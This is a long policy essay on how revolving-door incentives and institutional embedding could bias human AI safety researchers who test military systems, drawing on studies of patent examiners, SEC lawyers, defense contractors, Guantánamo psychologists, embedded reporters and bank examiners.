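A safety researcher with a secure salary may still be thinking about her next job. In theory, a firm can promise an official a job more credibly than a bribe, but economists have made opposite predictions about whether the prospect of a job makes officials more lenient or stricter.

According to the *rent-seeking* hypothesis, officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The *human capital* hypothesis is that they become tougher, because firms want people who know the rules and have shown they can use them. A law firm that defends companies against fraud charges might rather hire the government lawyer who beat it than one who let its clients off. Which hypothesis is right should depend on whether employers pay for skill or for influence over the official's former colleagues.

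### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

Some of the best evidence that officials are lenient toward future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018) linked just over a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers than to other firms, a difference of about 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate.

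Several findings count against the explanation that examiners went to work for firms they admired for sending good applications. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical specialty, so examiners can't pick the easy ones. The patents they granted to future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that the inventions were weaker. The favoritism was also strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

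Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that might have hired them but didn't. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the examiner's future employer. Examiners who later left the patent office also favored firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed did not. Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings are more likely than explicit deals.

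Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms. In cases that involved damages, these lawyers won more than their colleagues, but they were no more likely to charge a chief executive or refer a case for criminal prosecution.

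The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. On deHaan and colleagues' measure of how often each firm did so, a rise from the middle to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But on some of these measures, lawyers who joined such firms were more lenient if they had worked in Washington, near the SEC's leaders, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff, which may mean that those firms valued contacts more than skill.

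The SEC study covers only cases the agency had already filed, and a lawyer could help a future employer more by never filing a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation. Ed deHaan and his colleagues tried to test for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped. They found no sign that lawyers were more lenient in those cases. DeHaan also acknowledged, in an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, that the lawyers who left might have chosen the easiest cases to win.

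The two jobs also reward different behavior. A patent examiner helps a law firm by approving an application it filed, whereas an SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages hurts the firm's client and may increase demand for good defense lawyers. Court cases are public, so a tough lawyer can build a reputation. An examiner's rejection is less likely to be noticed because it is one of many, and supervisors approve most decisions without much scrutiny.

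A person can also be rigorous in general but lenient towards a future employer. The Chicago Booth article describes research by Elisabeth Kempf on analysts who rate the safety of companies' debt. Those who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues overall but less accurate about the firms they joined. Kempf had few examples of this, and thought the revolving door might still do more good than harm. Still, an average over all of someone's work could hide leniency towards one firm.

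By analogy, a safety researcher who publishes a serious fault in a model shows her skill to every AI company, but she can't do this if the finding is classified. A researcher who decides whether a company's system passes a test is in much the same position as a patent examiner, since her approval directly benefits a possible employer.

### How many people move, and what firms gain

*Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 14 of the largest Pentagon contractors. In 2019 they employed 1,718 people who had recently left the Pentagon as senior officials or as acquisition officials, who buy its weapons and services. Raytheon employed 315 of them. The 1,718 were fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 100,000 such officials who had left since 2014, although others may have joined firms outside the audit. Ten of the contractors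 gave GAO lists naming a total of 816 former officials, but GAO found 1,149 at the same companies by checking military personnel records against tax data.

Moves to defense companies are much more common among the most senior officers. According to a count by the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a more restrained US foreign policy, 26 of the 32 four-star officers who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 went on to work for companies with significant defense business (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Senator Warren's staff counted at least 672 former officials, officers and members of Congress who worked as lobbyists, directors or executives for the top 20 defense companies in 2022 (Giorno, 2023, *The revolving door for military lobbyists is stronger than ever*). These counts cover different groups, so they don't show whether such moves are becoming more common.

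Research on moves between the Pentagon and its contractors provides little evidence about AI companies. GAO chose the contractors it studied by the value of their business with the Pentagon in 2019, and none of them was an AI developer like OpenAI. Eliet-Doillet, who studies officials' moves into start-ups, notes that earlier research mostly concerned large, established firms.

Emery and Faccio (2025), in *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, tested whether firms hired officials to reward them for past favors. They followed more than 420,000 people in top corporate jobs and looked at when their firms won government contracts. If the jobs were rewards, a firm should win more contracts before hiring the official. Instead, firms were almost twice as likely to win contracts afterwards, and Emery and Faccio found no systematic evidence of corrupt exchanges, even among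 former presidential appointees.

However, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract at a higher price if they had won it after hiring a former official. Emery and Faccio estimate the cost to taxpayers at nearly $30 billion between 2000 and 2018. They suggest that former officials may know how to win contracts with low bids and raise the price later. Some of these firms may have hired officials because they already planned to seek more government work, so the hires may not have caused the whole increase.

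A safety researcher who has worked for the Pentagon knows how it tests AI systems and which results worry its officials. A company that hires her could use that knowledge to make a safer product or to get a weak one through the tests.

### What American law forbids

The strictest American rule applies while people are still in government. Under section 208 of the federal criminal code, an official may not take a substantial part in a specific matter that would affect her own finances or those of her spouse or minor children. The rule also covers the finances of any organization where she is negotiating for a job. Small shareholdings are exempt, and agencies can grant waivers. Ethics regulations also require an official to step aside from matters affecting a company once she starts looking for work there, for example by sending it a résumé.

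Other rules apply after people leave. The table gives the main ones for defense officials, as GAO described them in 2021.

| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any former federal employee | Try to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a specific matter, such as a contract, on which they personally did substantial work | Life |
| Any former federal employee | Do the same in a matter that was under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
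| Former senior officials | Contact their old agency on someone else's behalf to influence a decision | One year |
| People who held certain procurement roles, or made certain decisions, involving more than $10 million | Accept pay from the contractor concerned, except from a division that makes different products | One year |
| Former generals, admirals and civilians of equal rank | Lobby the Pentagon, or other senior officials about defense, or help others prepare to do so | One year for one and two stars, two years for three and four |

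The last rule is section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018. Some former officials must also get a written opinion from a government ethics lawyer before they accept pay from a defense contractor.

GAO knew of only a handful of reported violations by former defense personnel in the previous decade. The number may be low because nearly everyone obeys the rules, and the Defense Department's ethics office thought that most big contractors took them seriously. It may also be low because the department's inspector general did not keep count of alleged or confirmed violations. In one case from 2017, a manager at the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service sought work at Amazon and other companies while working on a major cloud computing contract. The inspector general found that he had failed to disclose his negotiations with Amazon and lied about them. The Justice Department declined to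 prosecute.

### What the rules allow

Most of these rules restrict what former officials do in a new job, not which job they take. GAO points out that an official who administered a contract for the government may leave and help the contractor with the same contract, as long as she doesn't contact the agency or share nonpublic information. Section 1045 restricts this kind of help when it supports lobbying, but only for the most senior officials.

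Suppose a civilian scientist at the Pentagon tests an AI company's model for signs of deception. She must withdraw from the testing if she owns a substantial number of shares in the company or is discussing a job there, but not if she only hopes to work there one day. When she leaves the Pentagon, she can usually join the company immediately, unless she held certain procurement roles. She is permanently barred from arguing the company's side to the government over the contract she worked on, but she can advise colleagues who do.

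A researcher who leaves the Pentagon for an AI company may not tell her new employer the department's secret test questions. But she will remember which kinds of question exposed a model's faults, and both she and her employer may struggle to separate that knowledge from her general expertise. Nobody outside the company is likely to see her advice.

These rules were also written for people leaving the government. They generally cover an academic on temporary loan to an agency, but a researcher whom an AI company pays to work with the military is usually not a government employee. If she later moves to another contractor, the main limits on her will be her secrecy agreements and her old employment contract. OpenAI's researchers with security clearances would normally be in this position.

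In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen section 1045. The proposal would end the one-year lobbying limit for one- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*. More senior people would still have to wait two years, but only before lobbying the part of the department where they had recently worked. The proposal would also end the limits on behind-the-scenes help. The Pentagon said that these limits were hard to enforce and that section 1045 made it harder to recruit and keep staff, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute called this reasoning a "cop-out" and said that describing one's work as "consulting" was a well-known way around cooling-off periods.

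The Pentagon's view has some independent support from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), though this nonprofit does much of its research for the department. IDA found section 1045 the most problematic of the ethics provisions it reviewed. It argued that limits on behind-the-scenes help have little to do with stopping former officials from exerting improper influence, and are a poor way to protect nonpublic information. IDA has a point about influence, since a retired general who drafts a memo for colleagues isn't using his friendships at the Pentagon. But he may still be using what he learned there, and the limits on direct contact don't prevent that.

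### Britain after 2025

British rules deal more directly with the job itself. For up to two years after leaving government, ministers and many officials must seek advice or permission before accepting certain outside work. The conditions may include a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or limits on which projects they may join. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments handled the most senior cases, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government then abolished it and divided its work between the Civil Service Commission, which deals with senior officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. Ministers who seriously break the rules can now be expected to give up their severance pay.

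Government departments still decide most other cases themselves. Junior staff usually need to apply only if the new job raises a particular concern, such as past official dealings with the employer. A British government researcher who had tested a company's AI system might need permission to join that company, while an American in the same position might not. But Britain enforces its rules through employment terms and political pressure, where the United States has criminal penalties.

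Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026) describes a quick move by a British special adviser, a political appointee who helps ministers. He left the Ministry of Defence in August 2023 and became a director at Helsing, a German company that makes AI for the military, that November. In February 2024 he was back at the ministry with his new employer for what it called a "routine industry engagement" meeting. Prospect found no evidence that anyone had broken the rules. The 2025 reform changed who oversees such moves more than it changed what people may do.

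### Technology executives in uniform

Some people now hold a military post and a technology job at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. According to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, the four will help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology.

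The Army has responded to concerns about conflicts of interest by saying that the executives will not be involved in its contracts with private companies. Toh and Ayoub reply that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' technology. Both can be true, because an officer who never sees a contract could persuade the Army that every headquarters needs a language model, which OpenAI and Meta both make.

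Section 208 applies to reserve officers on active duty, but only in "particular matters". The Pentagon's ethics officials told GAO that such matters focus on specific people or a small, identifiable group. They gave the example of a policy that affects only makers of military aircraft. Advice to buy one company's model would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether advice to use more AI throughout the Army would, even though companies that sell AI would benefit.

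The arrangement lets the Army get advice from people who have built large AI systems without matching their salaries or persuading them to leave their jobs. If the Army publishes what they work on and when they recuse themselves, outsiders could check some of its assurances. None of the four is primarily a safety researcher, but the Army could use the same arrangement to bring in a company's head of safety, who would then be advising one of her employer's customers.

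Others have changed jobs outright. Michael Obadal left a senior post at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and became under secretary of the Army in September 2025. Toh and Ayoub report that he promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and step aside from most matters affecting the company's finances. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, names people who have moved in each direction. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Christian Brose went from staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, to chief strategy officer of Anduril. Some technology investors also sit on panels that advise the Pentagon, which raises similar problems.

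### Where a safety researcher might go next

Safety researchers have few possible employers. A handful of companies own the most advanced models, and several of them, including Google and OpenAI, sell to the Pentagon. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes also hire safety researchers, but most can't offer access to unreleased models or match the companies' pay. No known study has tracked where researchers go after working with the military.

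The patent evidence suggests that a small job market could influence even someone with no particular employer in mind. Examiners favored nearby firms that never hired them, presumably because those firms might have done so. Nearly every leading AI company is a possible employer for a safety researcher, so she might avoid a reputation for causing trouble with military customers. Stepping aside from one company's contract would not remove that incentive.

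But AI companies may also want researchers who find serious faults, since a missed fault can harm a company far more than a delay. Researchers often help choose new colleagues, and many dislike military work. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred at OpenAI signed an open letter in 2026 against the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous killing, according to the Bulletin. A researcher hoping to work with those people could damage her prospects by defending a weak military system. Her incentives would be different if she wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon for a company like Anduril.

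### The case for letting people move

The Pentagon needs people who understand AI well enough to question its suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, has guidelines on responsible AI for contractors. Toh and Ayoub describe the unit's 2022 review of how well contractors followed them. It found that the Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check and relied on vendors to monitor themselves. Barring industry researchers from government could leave the Pentagon more dependent on what companies say about their own products.

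Restrictions on later jobs can also deter people from joining the government. De Chiara and Schwarz note that officials may accept lower government salaries because they expect well-paid work afterwards. If the government restricts that work, it must pay more or hire less skilled staff. Thomas Wollmann, whose study found favoritism, told Chicago Booth that he generally supported efforts to slow the revolving door, but he agreed that the government would not have "a large pool to draw from" if it relied on its own ranks for legal expertise.

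The rules on financial interests can deter AI researchers just as much. A researcher may hold much of her wealth in shares of a private company and be unable to sell them quickly. If she keeps them when she joins the Pentagon, she may have to step aside from the very work it hired her to do.

A cooling-off period is also harder on some people than others. A retired general who may not lobby for a year can still sit on a company's board. If a ban kept an AI researcher from working on advanced models for a year, much of what she knew could be out of date when she returned. For researchers, the kind of work a cooling-off period forbids may matter more than its length, which some campaigners want to extend.

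## How working inside an institution changes professional judgment

A safety researcher who wants no further contract or job from the military may still come to see its systems as the military does. People who work inside an institution tend to adopt its goals, and they depend on colleagues for much of what they know. In a war zone, they may also depend on those colleagues for their lives. This change in judgment can happen without bribery, threats or secrecy, and the researcher may not notice it.

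### Experiments on taking sides

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether paying people for accuracy could remove the kind of bias the forensic experts showed.

In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four. One played the buyer of a company called E-Settle, one played the seller, and the other two were their agents. All four read the same information about the company. The buyer and seller announced what they thought it was worth, and their agents endorsed these figures or suggested changes. Each agent then gave the experimenters a valuation that neither the buyer nor the seller would see. The experimenters told agents to be as impartial as they could and offered them an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the estimate of eight accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

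The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and others hoped their client would give them more work. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. Agents favored their client even when they gained nothing by it. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, too few to rule out a modest effect of money.

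In another experiment, also with 112 people, every agent received the same fee. Some never met their client, while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The agents' private valuations again differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, but meeting the client made no significant difference. The agents were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', 57 percent took it, but only 25 percent of the valuations were that close.

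Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors judged five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but these auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned bias and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

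Moore and colleagues suggest that once people have argued for one side, its arguments come to mind more easily. A safety researcher could have this problem after helping a program office make its case for funding, if she then had to judge whether its system was ready. Her professional reputation should matter more to her than $3, and wanting to protect it might limit her bias. Fixed scoring rules might also help, as they seemed to for the forensic experts.

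### Concessions that add up

The experiments were short, but a researcher may work with the same people for years. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realizing how compromised they are.

A researcher runs 200 trials of a system that identifies vehicles, and it makes serious errors in 16 of them, or 8 percent. The engineers point out that 40 of the trials used thick smoke, which the first unit to receive the system is unlikely to encounter. She removes those trials, which included seven of the errors, leaving nine errors in 160 trials, or 5.6 percent. A sergeant then shows her that a trained operator would have caught five of the nine, so she counts only the other four. The error rate she calculates has fallen to 2.5 percent without any change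 to the system.

She could defend both changes, and the people who suggested them knew more than she did about how soldiers would use the system. A tester who kept all 200 trials might have exaggerated the danger. But both changes lowered the error rate, and nobody on the program had a reason to suggest one that would raise it, such as testing operators who had not slept. If the army later sends the system to a smokier place, officers may remember the 2.5 percent but not how she arrived at it.

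### Psychologists and military interrogations

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military used psychologists to advise interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. In 2005 the American Psychological Association, the country's main professional body for psychologists, set up a task force on the ethics of such work. The task force wrote 12 guidelines, which the association's board adopted as an emergency measure less than a week later. Critics suspected that the Pentagon had influenced the guidelines, and the association eventually hired a law firm to investigate.

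Hoffman, Carter and colleagues examined more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people for *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (2015). They concluded that the American Psychological Association's ethics director, sometimes with other officials, had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the association's ethics guidelines loose, so that they restricted the military no more than its existing rules did.

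Over the next three years, according to Hoffman and colleagues, the ethics director regularly sought approval from a senior Army psychologist before deciding what the association should say in public. He also worked secretly with Pentagon officials to defeat proposals to ban psychologists from interrogations at Guantánamo. The association mainly wanted to win the Pentagon's favor, but it also wanted good publicity and no limits on the growth of psychology in this field.

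Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that association officials knew of the program of "enhanced interrogation techniques", which included waterboarding. But these officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more. In their emails, they discussed at length how to build influence with the Pentagon and handle the press, but wrote little about which position was ethically right.

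The association stopped speaking independently, because it cleared its statements with the military it was supposed to advise. Its judgment also suffered, because its officials hardly considered the ethical question. Much of this was a deliberate strategy, unlike the unnoticed bias in the experiments.

Military psychologists dispute these findings. Their division of the association set up a group to respond, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page. Three retired Army colonels named in the review, Morgan Banks, Debra Dunivin and Larry James, sued for defamation, saying it falsely accused them of promoting torture. They have argued that military rules already prohibited abusive interrogation when the task force met. If so, guidelines that added nothing to those rules did less harm than the review implies. But the association would still have given up its independence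 by letting an Army psychologist approve its statements.

The lawsuit has not settled who is right. A trial court dismissed it and an appeals panel revived it, but the full appeals court set aside the panel's decision in January 2024, according to *Banks v. Hoffman*, a case summary from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A panel revived the case again on May 15, 2026. It wanted more evidence on issues including whether sending someone a link to the review counted as publishing it again, according to a brief by the policy group TechFreedom (2026). In June the defendants were asking the full court to rehear the case. Hoffman and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not compel witnesses to talk, lacked security clearances and had incomplete records.

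In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. It also barred them from working at Guantánamo, except to treat military personnel or to work for the detainees or an independent human rights group. The Pentagon then sharply reduced psychologists' involvement with detainees there. In 2018 the council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat the detainees. The ban protects the profession's independence, but it also removes psychologists who might have noticed and reported abuse.

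The association was more like an AI safety institute writing standards for military systems than a single researcher running tests. An institute that hoped for the Pentagon's cooperation could similarly let officials approve a standard for autonomous weapons and then present the standard as its own. The justification for the psychologists' role is also similar. The task force discussed psychologists as safety officers who would help keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", much as OpenAI offers its cleared researchers as additional assurance.

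### Anthropologists with combat brigades

According to *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price, 2017), the US Army created the Human Terrain System in 2007, when it feared defeat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The program placed civilian social scientists with military units to help commanders understand local society. Most worked with combat brigades between 2007 and 2014 (Sims, 2015, *The Human Terrain System*). Supporters claimed that better understanding would reduce American and civilian casualties. *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (CounterPunch, 2015), a critical account, disputes the supporters' description of the work and puts the program's cost at more than $725 million.

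The executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) publicly disapproved of the Human Terrain System, a US Army program that placed anthropologists with military units. The association's ethics code required anthropologists to explain who they were, obtain people's free consent and avoid harming them. The board argued that this would be difficult for someone traveling with soldiers. Villagers might not feel able to refuse an interview, and commanders might use their answers to choose targets. The board also feared that people elsewhere would mistake other anthropologists for military agents.

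The board relied mostly on public information because its commission on military and intelligence work had not yet studied the program systematically. The board also condemned the war, so supporters of the program may have seen the statement as political. The commission's first report, which the board received that November, covered more kinds of military and intelligence work and did not oppose all of it.

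In its 2009 report on the Human Terrain System, the commission objected to research in which military missions determined the questions and no outsider reviewed the work, especially in a war where people might feel coerced. Such research "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology", according to a passage quoted in DMZ Hawaii's *Anthropology Association Condemns Work with U.S. Counterinsurgency*.

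The social scientists lost independence mainly in their choice of what to study, which the unit's mission determined. They also depended on soldiers for protection, and three of them died after attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan. This dependence could have affected their judgment, but the association's findings do not show that it did. The board and the commission assessed the conditions of the work but did not compare the social scientists' conclusions with those of independent colleagues.

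Much of the concern about consent doesn't apply to a safety researcher who tests software in a laboratory, because she doesn't interview villagers. The 2009 objection to the lack of outside review applies more directly. If a commander chooses what she tests and only his staff read the results, nobody else can notice which questions she left out.

The social scientists were there to help the mission succeed, so they were more like the engineers OpenAI may send to combatant commands than like independent testers. A safety researcher who accompanied those engineers could easily end up doing their work. If a model failed the night before an operation, the unit would want her to fix it, and she might later have to evaluate her own repair.

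### Reporters traveling with American units

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 600 journalists lived and traveled with American and allied units. Other reporters covered the war without joining a unit, so researchers had a comparison group, which the cases of the psychologists and anthropologists lack.

*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) analyzed 291 articles from four American newspapers. The articles came from the first five days of ground operations in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the 1991 Gulf War and the war in Afghanistan that began in 2001. Trained readers scored each article's tone towards the military from 1 (least favorable) to 7 (most favorable). Stories by embedded reporters averaged 4.27, slightly above the midpoint of 4, and those by non-embedded reporters averaged 3.42. Embedded reporters also portrayed individual soldiers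 as more trustworthy and wrote more about particular events and less about the wider war.

The study has some weaknesses. The four people who scored the articles worked in public affairs for the Department of Defense. Pfau and colleagues reply that any bias would have affected both groups of stories, but the scorers might have particularly liked the stories by embedded reporters. The comparison also mixes different wars. Of the 271 stories with a tone score, 177 were by reporters who were not embedded or whose status was unclear, but only 120 of the 271 concerned the 2003 invasion, so at least 57 of the comparison stories must have been about the earlier wars. Coverage of the 2003 invasion as a whole was also no more favorable than coverage of those wars, even though so many reporters were embedded.

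*A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) avoided mixing wars by studying 452 articles about Iraq from 2003 and 2004. Embedded stories again had a more favorable tone, but the gap was less than half as large, with scores of 4.48 for embedded stories and 4.13 for nonembedded ones. Only 50 of the stories in the comparison were by embedded reporters, and people from the Department of Defense again scored them all.

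*Controlling the Media in Iraq*, an article by the sociologist Andrew Lindner in Contexts, describes a study of the content, rather than the tone, of 742 articles by 156 reporters from the first six weeks of the war. About half of the embedded reporters' articles described combat, so they didn't avoid grim subjects. But they used soldiers as sources in 93 percent of their articles and mentioned civilian deaths in only 12 percent. Reporters who traveled independently mentioned civilian deaths in 30 percent of their articles, and those based in Baghdad did so in half.

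Lindner thinks restricted movement explains this pattern better than sympathy for the soldiers. A reporter in a military convoy could not get out to interview people in a town the convoy had just passed. Reporters based in Baghdad also had a narrow view, but from the civilians' side. Editors' decisions may also explain some of the difference, since a newspaper that sent someone to live with a unit presumably wanted stories about soldiers.

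Embedding seems to have limited what reporters covered more than it distorted their judgment. If Lindner is right, even a reporter who avoided all sympathy for the troops would have written little about civilians.

A safety researcher who sits with the operators of a targeting system could have the same problem. She would learn how they interpret its warnings and what they do when it is slow, but would probably never meet anyone whose house it had mistaken for a military post. Her report could accurately describe everything she saw and still leave out the worst errors. Reports from local hospitals or aid workers might help, but reminding her to stay impartial would not help much.

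### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks, and some of its examiners have worked inside the banks they oversee. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim could interview staff freely in return for keeping the results secret. His report stayed secret until a commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

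Beim concluded that the New York Fed's biggest obstacle was its own culture, which had become too cautious and too deferential to the banks, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often made them weaken their findings to fit a consensus. One employee told Beim's team they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks on the job. Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up, and encouraging them to do so.

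The examiners had become less able to raise concerns inside their own institution before the question of telling the public arose. An examiner could judge a bank correctly and still find her criticism missing from the final report. After this happened a few times, she might stop looking for problems that her managers would not accept.

Beim's evidence came from interviews after a disaster, when employees had reason to blame their bosses, and he had no similar regulator for comparison. However, the New York Fed itself had asked for the study and had little to gain from an unflattering account.

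Hiring people who speak up may not be enough. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest and said her managers pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed fired her after about seven months, citing her performance, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded many of her meetings, and the recordings became public in 2014. According to opening remarks at a U.S. Senate hearing that year (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), such accounts suggested that the New York Fed was back to "business as usual".

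Of the four professions, bank examiners are most like safety researchers who test military systems. Both work among the people whose mistakes they are supposed to find, and both send their findings through managers who need to stay on good terms with those people. Some agencies rotate examiners so that they don't become too close to the people they examine. But bank examiners have legal powers that safety researchers usually lack, and their employer is separate from the banks. A safety researcher may work for the company that sells the system, so her position is probably weaker.

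### What insiders can see and correct

Some faults are discovered only because professionals work inside the institution. In late 2002 Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, learned of abusive interrogations at Guantánamo and warned his superiors. The warning reached Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, who pressed Pentagon leaders to stop the abuse. In January 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the harshest techniques on a list he had signed the month before.

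A psychologist outside the government could not have seen the evidence that alarmed Gelles. Gelles also had an advantage many insiders lack, because his service was separate from the unit conducting the interrogations. Mora was senior enough to take the matter to the Pentagon's leaders. Their success was limited, since Rumsfeld approved a new set of techniques in April and abuse continued elsewhere. But within weeks they achieved more than outside critics could have without the records.

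A safety researcher inside a program may also find faults while they are still easy to correct. Suppose engineers are deciding how confident a system must be before it labels a vehicle hostile. A researcher working with them can show that a lower threshold would put ambulances at risk, and they can raise it that afternoon. An outside tester might find the same problem two years later, after the army has trained soldiers to use the system and paid the contractor.

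Officers may also be more willing to believe someone who has worked alongside them. Haigh and colleagues found that their readers rated stories by embedded reporters as more authoritative than others, at 5.24 against 4.76 on a seven-point scale. The readers had military backgrounds, which was a weakness when they judged tone but is useful here because it suggests how a military audience might respond. But this trust may also lead officers to accept an insider's mistaken reassurances along with her warnings.

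The experiments on buyers and sellers can't show whether an insider's knowledge makes up for her bias, because all the agents had the same information. A safety researcher inside a program usually knows more than one outside it, so her estimate may be closer to the truth even if it is biased.

Suppose a system's real error rate is 10 percent. Outsiders have no consistent bias, but they have so little data that their estimates are typically wrong by four percentage points. Insiders have better data, which reduces their random error to one point, but working in the program biases all their estimates downward by two points. With both errors combined, a typical insider is wrong by about 2.2 points. A commander who can consult only one person should therefore ask the insider.

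With ten people of each kind, the outsiders become more accurate as a group if their mistakes are independent. Most of those mistakes cancel out, so their average estimate is typically wrong by about 1.3 points. The insiders' average is still wrong by about two points because they share the same bias. These numbers are invented, and real outsiders may share mistakes too, especially if they all rely on the same news reports. But a military that already has several safety researchers inside a program may learn more from one outsider with access to the test data than from another insider.

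## Scientific advisers to the Pentagon who dissented or had outside interests

American governments have long sought outside opinions on weapons from part-time advisers, who keep their jobs elsewhere and come to Washington for a few days at a time. Because most of their income doesn't come from the military, they risk less by disagreeing with it. But some are paid by companies that profit from their advice. None of the advisers described here was an AI safety researcher, but safety researchers may be asked to sit on the same kinds of boards.

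### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, designed the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb when he was 23 and advised the government on weapons for decades. In 1969 he began a second term on the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of about twenty scientists who advised the White House, often on missiles and nuclear weapons.

That year Garwin also led a White House panel on the supersonic transport, a passenger jet that Boeing was developing largely with government money. The panel recommended that the government stop paying for it, but President Nixon decided to continue, and the White House kept the report secret. When committees of Congress invited Garwin to testify in 1970, he had to choose whether to decline, resign first, or testify while still an adviser. The aircraft was civilian, but any adviser with confidential information might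 face the same choice. Garwin kept his seat and testified against the project, speaking for himself and relying on public information. He said, for example, that one of these planes would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets.

Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The White House released the panel's report that August, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. If Garwin had stayed silent, Congress would have voted without hearing from the scientist who led the government's technical review.

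Garwin's critics can reasonably argue that a president may stop asking for frank advice if his advisers then campaign against his decisions. Even if every fact Garwin used was public, Congress probably gave his opinion more weight because he advised the president. Garwin's defenders can reply that he betrayed no confidence, and that advising a president on some questions doesn't oblige a scientist to keep quiet about all of them.

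A safety researcher with a security clearance could follow Garwin's example only where public evidence supports her point. Anyone with the right training could estimate a jet engine's noise from published data, but if a classified targeting system confuses ambulances with military trucks, there may be no public data that shows it.

Garwin stayed on the committee until 1972 and continued to advise the government long after. In 2016 President Obama gave him the Medal of Freedom. The White House had few ways to hurt him because he had a secure job at IBM and rare expertise, but it had more power over the committee.

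### Why Nixon abolished the science committee

After his reelection in November 1972, Nixon asked appointees across the government to resign. He accepted the resignations of the science committee's members and did not replace them. In January 1973 he announced that he would abolish the White House science office that supported the committee, and he moved its duties to the National Science Foundation, which funds university research.

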